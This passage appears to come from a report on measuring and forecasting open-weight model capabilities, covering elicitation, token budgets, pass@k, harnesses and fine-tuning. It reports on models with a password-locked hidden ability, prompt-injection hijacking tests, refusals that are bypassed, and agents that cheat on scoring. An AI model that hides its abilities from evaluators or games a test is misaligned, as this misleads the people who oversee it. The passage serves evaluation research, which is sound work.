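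Even the ranking of models becomes unreliable when their scores are close. *No Second Run* (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from one stage of pretraining before and after fine-tuning. The checkpoint that ranked sixth beforehand came first afterwards, and the original leader came third. The two were never more than 0.7 points apart, so noise could explain much of the change in order. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after fine-tuning on examples can also be a misleading guide to the score after reinforcement learning. It reports that Qwen3 models finished close together after reinforcement learning despite different fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that the checkpoint with the better fine-tuned score can end up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. Forecasting a reasoning model from the scores of an early instruction-following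 version risks this error.

If somebody has already post-trained the same base model, that result is a better guide to what another run will improve than any test of the base model alone. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which individual problems improved in separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model. The gains in one run had a correlation of 0.52 with those in a run from a different family, compared with 0.36 for the best signal from the base model. On a second base model, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17.

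Part of that agreement is an artefact. If the base model happens to do badly on a problem in testing, both runs' gains on that problem look bigger. When the researchers used separate samples of the base model's answers for the two runs, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. These were still higher than the correlations for the base-model signals (0.28 and 0.16), but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between problems.

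The paper recommends running the base model and one post-trained version a few dozen times on each problem, then expecting new training to help most on the problems where the post-trained version improved most over the base model. Usually only the developer can do this before the weights are public, but anyone can do it after release, once the first good fine-tuned version appears.

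## Testing a model without underestimating it

Once a model is finished, testers can measure its abilities directly instead of relying on lags and scaling laws. The usual mistake at this stage is to run the model badly and get a score that is too low. Testers can close much of this elicitation gap without changing the weights, by fixing faults in the setup, improving the harness and letting the model work for longer. It makes sense to try these changes before any fine-tuning, because they usually take fewer resources and a faulty setup would spoil the fine-tuned model's scores too.

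A sensible order of work is:

1. Check that the servers run the model correctly, with undamaged weights and the full context length.
2. Use the developer's recommended settings and prompt.
3. Reproduce at least one score that the developer has published.
4. Read the failed attempts.
5. Fix failures that have nothing to do with the task, such as answers in the wrong format or malformed tool commands.
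6. Raise the token budget and the number of attempts until the score stops rising or the money runs out.
7. Run the final setup on tasks that nobody used while developing it.

Raising the budget before fixing the tool commands just produces longer failures. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly advises researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, look for egregious failures and keep test data from leaking into development. Researchers who follow it also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI says that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It also admits that elicitation is partly a craft, so two competent teams may get different scores from the same weights.

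### Serving faults, prompts and refusals

CAISI followed the first three steps when it tested GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to users. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt and the maximum amount of reasoning, then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

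Reproducing a score is a good check for the effort it takes, since most serious faults would lower the score. But both of those tests consist of short questions, so they might not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks, such as a harness that drops the model's earlier reasoning after each tool command. The developer can also be responsible for a mismatch, as was partly the case with Reflection 70B.

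For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. The prompt contains no mathematical help, so perhaps the grading program failed to find some answers without it, or Z.ai had trained the model to work in that format. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three tests, so even a 5% drop would at least double its wrong answers. If the other four models' scores had stayed the same, that drop would also have put GLM-5.2 last in CAISI's table on all three tests.

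Refusals can lower a score too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got around this. Testers who counted those refusals as failures would have underestimated what people can do with the weights, since users can train the model not to refuse.

### The harness

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much a harness can improve a model's results on SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software. AISI compared the strongest model of the time in a minimal harness with the strongest agent anyone had built around such a model. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since shrunk. AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or harness builders haven't yet caught up with the newest models.

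If a model scores higher in one harness than in another without cheating, the higher score is the better estimate of $C(m,b)$, as long as users can get that harness within the budget. The gap doesn't show that the model could do the same work without the harness, or that a rival model would gain as much from it. The harness itself may supply some of the skill. If its builders studied the benchmark and added a routine to suit it, the gain could disappear on other work. Testers should therefore use the same harness for every model when ranking them, but try several when they want to know the most that users will get from one model.

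AISI also thinks that elicitation experiments might be a cheap way to forecast later models, presumably because developers may build into those models what now takes a clever harness. The SWE-bench record suggests that this process takes more than one generation. Even the newest models in the minimal harness had not matched the previous generation's best agent, so a forecast based on that agent's score would have been too high.

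### Token budgets

Most tests of AI agents stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens and count it as a failure, even if the model was one step from finishing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these limits understate what models can do. The AISI team ran six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple harness, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the working text grew too long, the model summarised the older part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in only half of the attempts was it told whether each answer was right.

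The table compares the highest budget testers typically use with the budget in the study. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
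| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores may be able to rise well beyond the 1.3 points gained, because the study raised the budget by just 37% and the score was still climbing nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. By contrast, a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing to the HealthBench score. The two largest gains are uncertain, with a reported spread of 10 or 11 points each, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

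Testers typically use smaller budgets than these on some software tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain comes below the upper end of the typical budget range, so how much of it a published score reflects depends on the budget the testers chose.

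#### Has the curve flattened?

A single score can't show whether a model had more to give. Testers can find out from the attempts they have already made, by noting how many tokens each success took and plotting the success rate against the budget. McFadyen and colleagues then measure the slope at the right-hand end:

$$g=\frac{y(T)-y(T/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $T$ is the largest budget tested and $y$ is the score in percentage points. If the score rises from 58.5 to 60 over the last doubling of the budget, $g$ is $1.5/0.301$, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if $g$ is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

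By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with data on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The two that had stopped improving were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which got stuck early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit or that the test has little left to measure.

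The rule is strict, and small samples make its results unstable. Each Terminal-Bench curve is based on 430 attempts (86 tasks, five times each), so two successes during the last doubling are enough for the curve to count as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per curve, one success is enough. It is safer to look at the whole curve and count how many successes came late.

If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound and testers should report it as one. Extending the curve a little is reasonable, but AISI lists predicting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs as an open question. A curve that looks flat is evidence only about the harness and the way of using tokens that were tested.

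#### Long tasks and new models

Work with the security company Irregular gave AISI early evidence that the usual token limits were too low. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

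AISI later found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

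The token budget affects trends as well as single scores. Like METR, AISI estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, but it uses cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. For the best models, this estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year of releases is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A forecaster who extends the low-budget trend will underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving, at least for users who can afford the larger budget.

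The lag behind closed models is more stable. When AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

These results may not carry over to every kind of work. Extra tokens seem to help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software tasks. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test, even when their overall curve is higher.

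#### Choosing a limit

A single attempt with a large token budget is affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated several times. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In an invented example, attempts limited to 2 million tokens cost $1 each and succeed 2% of the time, or $50 per success. At 10 million tokens, they cost $4 each and succeed 20% of the time, or $20 per success. At 50 million, they cost $12 each and succeed 30% of the time, or $40 per success.

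AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. That budget is a good guide to what an economical user would do, but it is too low for finding the model's limit. In the example, stopping there would miss a third of the successes found with the largest budget. For an open-weight model, the affordable budget will also grow after release, because the same money buys more tokens as computation gets cheaper. $C(m,b)$ then rises even if nobody invents a better method.

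Testers should also check how tokens count toward a limit. CAISI's limit of 500,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller than AISI's limits, but the two institutes count tokens differently. CAISI counts all output tokens, 23% of new input tokens, and another 2% of all input tokens, including those the model rereads. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens and reads 200,000 new ones, and its harness resends the history so often that total input reaches 10 million. AISI would count about 10 million tokens and CAISI 296,000.

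### Many attempts at one task

Users can also spend tokens on several independent attempts. The measure for this is pass@k, which testers usually estimate with a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They make $n$ attempts at a task, count the $c$ successes, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ of those attempts would include a success:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

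The estimate of pass@$k$ is 1 minus the fraction of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. If two of ten attempts succeed, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore $1-56/252$, or 78%.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives only 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. An observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than a rate that is too high by the same amount raises it. The formula above has no such bias, but it requires at least $k$ attempts and assumes that they are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that $n$ should be reasonably large compared with $k$.

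An unbiased estimate can still mislead when a model never succeeds. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is zero for every $k$ up to ten. But a model with a true success rate of 1% will fail all ten attempts 90% of the time, and a user who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can solve many more problems when it is given repeated attempts. The open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7%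 for $51.

These results also show why testers must estimate pass@k for each task and then average. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of success, the model would solve 58% of them within five attempts and practically all within 250. The real figures are much lower because the model solves some problems easily and others almost never.

Many short attempts can miss what a model could do in one long attempt. Forty attempts of 2.5 million tokens cost about as much as one attempt of 100 million, but none of the forty would finish The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least where a model has to work step by step in a computer environment, so a thorough tester tries both approaches.

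### Recognising the right answer

Making many attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. A programmer can run unit tests, and a mathematician can use software that checks formal proofs. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts helped very little without such a checker. When they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the share answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

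A perfect checker can also make guessing look like ability. Pythia-160M, a model that was tiny even by 2024 standards, produced at least one correct answer to 57% of mathematics problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, up from 0.27% with one attempt. Many of the answers are short numbers, so luck probably explains much of the increase. On programming contest problems, where a lucky guess is far less likely, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts.

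Feedback during an attempt makes a similar difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told it whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain relied on generous scoring, because they counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't drop. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so even an imperfect checker can be useful.

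A test used for forecasting should check the model's answers only in ways that users will be able to. A programmer can run unit tests, but a patient asking for medical advice has no comparable check. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, but failed attempts may alert the defender, and AISI's simulated networks carry no penalty for triggering alerts. A high pass@k on those networks therefore overstates what the same number of attempts would achieve against a well-defended network.

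### Predicting many attempts from few

Testers can afford perhaps a hundred attempts at each task, while the users of a popular model may make thousands. Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved, $s_k$, after $k$ attempts:

$$\ln s_k\approx a\,k^{b}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are negative for a share that rises towards 100%. Fitting the curve to the SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts gives $a=-1.84$ and $b=-0.21$. The curve gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% they measured, and 65% for 1,000 attempts, which they didn't test. The same kind of curve fitted most of their other results, but not all.

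*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic axes often fails. The estimates for different values of $k$ come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve's slope may also change between its early and later parts. In the paper's tests, this method often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems.

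They model the spread of difficulty instead. Each problem has its own success rate $p$, and they assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They find the values that best explain the number of successes on each problem, then average over the distribution:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big],\qquad p\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

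With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, for example, a model solves 17% of problems on the first attempt, 63% within 100 attempts and 85% within 10,000. The share solved rises slowly because the remaining problems are increasingly hard. At large $k$, the result depends almost entirely on how many problems have a success rate near zero, which $\alpha$ controls. The method therefore makes further attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far, since learning whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects the forecast.

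Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, on mathematics, programming and attempts to get past a model's refusals. Their method was the most accurate of those compared across the models and datasets they tried. One weakness for forecasting is that it uses a beta distribution, which gives no problem a success rate of exactly zero and so implies that the model will eventually solve every problem. The Pythia results show how wrong that could be. Kazdan's data can't show whether it is wrong here, because 10,000 attempts can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. The method also assumes, wrongly, that users don't learn from failed attempts.

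### Rare outputs among many users

The people who download a model will also prompt it in different ways, and one unusual prompt may produce an output that the testers never saw. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict this from a small sample. Its purpose is to warn developers about harmful outputs, but the statistics apply to any output that a tester can recognise.

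For each prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. This can be tiny without being zero. They then ask how high $p$ is for the best prompt in a hundred, a thousand or a million. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

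$$-\ln Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $A$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues fit them using only the ten most successful prompts in the sample, because ordinary prompts reveal little about the extremes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best prompt in 100 works once in a million tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. The base-10 logarithm of the success rate has moved from −6 to −4, a third closer to zero. If it moves another third closer with every tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester with 1,000 prompts might see no successes, although a large group of users would eventually find a prompt that works fairly often.

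The method did better than assuming a log-normal distribution for the logarithms of the probabilities, but its forecasts are rough. When Jones and colleagues predicted the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from at most 1,000, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. But 72% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average. Forecasts that are too high are usually safer here than ones that are too low, and the method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

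The forecasts never went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and the later prompts came from the same source as the earlier ones. Both limits are serious for an open-weight model. Its developer can't count the prompts that people run on their own machines, and users will share prompts that work and change the weights. The method is a reasonable way to estimate how much a small test misses, as long as people use the original weights in familiar ways.

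### Scores that are too high

Keeping the best of several prompts inflates a score, just as keeping the best of several Llama 4 variants does. Suppose testers try 20 equally good prompts on 100 tasks where the model's true success rate is 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about nine points too high on average. But testers use the same tasks for every prompt, so the errors are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to between six and seven points, which is still as large as many real gains from a better prompt.

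Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score from another. CAISI did this when it tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 while the model worked with emails and documents. It picked the best attack for each model on a development set, then measured that attack's success rate on separate tasks. Splitting 100 tasks in half raises the standard error of the reported score from five percentage points to seven, but removes the bias.

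Held-out tasks don't help if the answers are in the model's training data or if the model can find them online. Longer attempts probably make the second problem worse, because an agent that hasn't solved the task has more time to search the web or look for a flaw in the scoring. Testers should therefore read successful attempts as well as failed ones, starting with successes that came late or on unusually hard tasks.

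Testers who find cheating must decide how to count it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 10 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Counting the cheats as successes gives 60%, counting them as failures gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 56%. The 60% overstates the model's ability at the intended task. The 50% may understate it, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Leaving the cheats out assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Testers can narrow the range by closing the loophole and running those tasks again.

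## Using fine-tuning to find latent capability

People who download an open-weight model can change its weights as well as its prompts, harness and token budget, and a short training run sometimes brings out abilities that prompting had not revealed. Testers can look for such abilities before release by fine-tuning a copy of the model, but a higher score after training could mean either that the model already had the ability or that the training taught it.

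### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, not to give the best answer it can. The model may therefore give a poor answer when a prompt resembles training text that contains many poor answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

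Rewording a prompt requires the tester to guess which words matter. Fine-tuning depends less on such guesses because the training program compares the model's predictions with a good answer, token by token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. If the model can already produce good answers under some conditions, a small adjustment may be enough to make it do so by default.

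This suggests testing for latent ability by checking whether a model improves a lot after too little training to have taught it the skill. Suppose a model answers 40% of 3,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, then 60% after training on the answers to 500 other questions. The training data didn't contain the answers to the 600 additional questions it got right, so the model probably knew most of those answers already.

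No sharp line separates revealing a capability from teaching it. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, asking a model to imitate a professional translator can only bring out the French it knows, while pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt supplies some of the French. A 50-word glossary would fall in between, as do most training sets. A set of 800 worked solutions can't contain all of competition mathematics, but it may contain a few methods that help with many problems.

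As long as the training fits the budget, $C(m,b)$ is the same whether fine-tuning brought out a latent ability or taught a new one. The distinction matters more for predicting who will get the ability. Many different training recipes should bring out a latent ability, so somebody will probably find it soon after release, whereas teaching a new one depends on data that perhaps only a few people have.

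### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers don't know how much ability an ordinary model has, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out all of it. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password, treating the score with the password as the upper limit.

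They first fine-tuned the locked models on good examples, mostly written by GPT-4 or taken from the benchmark's own answers.

| Task | Locked model | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Nearly all |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Nearly all |
| Explaining the error in a piece of code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | A good part, but clearly less than the ceiling |
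| MMLU (multiple choice) | Mistral-7B | Nearly all, after a few hundred examples |

A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers. MMLU probably needed more examples because each of its answers is a single choice, which gives the model far less information than a full solution does.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, however many examples they got. The shortfall on explaining errors also seems to come from the examples, because the score came close to the ceiling when Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the strong model they had hidden. They point out that this weakens the conclusions from a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on the outputs of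 an earlier Claude.

Training on one kind of problem often unlocked the model's ability to solve others. Training on mathematics problems from a single category or difficulty level worked about as well as training on the full range, and training on mathematics could unlock coding ability. The effect usually spread to other subjects even when each had its own password, although on MMLU the result varied by subject. A user with good examples of only the easy part of a job might therefore unlock the model's ability to do the rest.

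Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the ability without any good examples, using only a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the ability in writing code and explaining errors, but only if the locked model's answers weren't too poor to begin with. It did worse in mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever produced a right answer to learn from. It failed on models that had learned to output random tokens when the password was missing. The researchers also had trouble getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all.

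These recovery rates are probably close to a best case. The researchers had usually trained the model for each task before hiding the ability, so good answers may have been unusually easy to bring back. The lock was also somewhat fragile, since training on more of the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. To check whether a lock added by fine-tuning is unusually easy to remove, the team trained tiny models (18 million parameters) with the lock from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much.

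### A thousand worked solutions

Two experiments from early 2025 looked for an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that did not reason at length before answering. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems with solutions chosen from those of human experts, DeepSeek's R1 and other models.

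| | Examples | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| s1 with forced extra thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% | 56.7% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 79.4% | 94.8% |

The forced extra thinking in the middle row is a change to the harness. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software keeps it going by adding the word "Wait" instead, which often makes the model check its work.

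LIMO's reported gain on AIME is about ten points bigger than that of s1 with extra thinking, almost entirely because LIMO reports a lower starting score. LIMO gives 16.5% and s1 gives 26.7% for the same weights on the same 30 problems. Ye and colleagues (LIMO) averaged 16 answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues (s1) generally used one. If they used one here, 26.7% is 8 problems out of 30.

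Both results pass the test for latent ability fairly easily. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, the whole s1 training set would be 10 million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which at $3 an hour is roughly $20. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the set correct. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from so few examples with so many mistakes. More likely it learned to work at length and check itself. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because the original model couldn't match s1 even with a majority vote over 64 answers.

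#### Choosing the examples

The same experiment would have found little latent capability with less suitable examples. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Picking 1,000 at random instead gave an AIME score of 36.7%, and selecting only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen 1,000, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. When Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 examples from a popular mathematics collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Testers who had tried only that collection might have concluded that the model had no latent capability to find.

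The cost of the final run therefore leaves out most of the work. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used strong models to discard the easy ones, but both teams published their data, so later users could skip that work. Qwen2.5 came out some months before the reasoning models that wrote many of these solutions, so a tester at its release could not have run either experiment. An elicitation gap can grow after release just because better examples become available.

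Reinforcement learning can also work with little data. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

#### How much mathematics Qwen had already seen

One objection is that the result is weak evidence about other models because Qwen2.5's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues tested part of this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500.

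The objection is right about the cause, but the result is still a case of latent ability. Fine-tuning can only reveal what pretraining has put there. The comparison does rule out a general rule that a thousand examples will unlock reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that almost any sophisticated reasoning ability could come out this way if the model has the necessary knowledge and sees the right examples, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. Both claims go well beyond the evidence of two experiments with one starting model, mostly in mathematics. For a subject the pretraining data barely covers, the Qwen1.5 result is the better guide.

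A more serious worry is that Qwen2.5's pretraining data might have included the test problems, because the AIME 2024 questions had been public since February 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues removed overlapping questions from their own examples, but nobody outside Qwen could remove them from that data. Memorisation probably isn't the main explanation, because LIMO's scores also rose on tests that Ye and colleagues had compiled from recent Chinese exams to avoid this problem. On questions from a 2024 high-school competition, for example, the score went from 27.3% to 75.4%.

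### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Fine-tuning on R1's solutions can pass on some of R1's methods, which makes it hard to tell whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. Reinforcement learning with automatic checking uses only the model's own attempts and whether each was right. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether a higher score after this training means the ability was already in the base model.

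#### The case that it only makes the model more reliable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. The models included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems held out from training.

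| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the single-attempt score but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of the same 20. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it was already capable of. However, a model trained on R1's outputs scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation did seem to add capability.

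A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so some critics want to count a success only if the reasoning is also sound. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for a small number of problems. Among the hardest problems the models solved in a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 out of 6, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the sample is too small to show how often it happens. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program has to pass every test.

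Later studies mostly agree for models of this kind. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This was an easy test, though, because the base model solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates the gain from outcome RL into three parts: the trained model may reach an answer before the token budget runs out, be right more often when it does, or solve problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts. The study found that the last was rare. Even on 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, most of the reasoning wasn't new. In a random sample, nine in ten of the apparently new steps that a human reader confirmed also appeared in the base model's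 answers. Testers could get some of the gain from finishing in time without training, by raising the token limit.

#### The case that it can do more

The strongest objection to Yue and colleagues' finding is that they tested only fairly short training on small models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* notes that ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported that it went beyond what its base model could do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that direct reinforcement learning could raise both the one-attempt and the 32-attempt scores.

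Whether training can go further depends partly on whether the model ever succeeds during training. Yue and colleagues generated eight attempts per problem at each step. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts ($1-0.95^8$). If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%, so training almost never has a success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues observed to this lack of successes, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a more pessimistic theoretical result, that in the worst case any method that learns only from whether the final answer is right may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model. This result is weak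 evidence about typical problems, but it suggests that more computing power won't always be enough.

*Primitives and Paths* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do:

- If the model sometimes solves the whole task, training can make success more frequent.
- If it has all the separate skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to, provided that it succeeds occasionally.
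- If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

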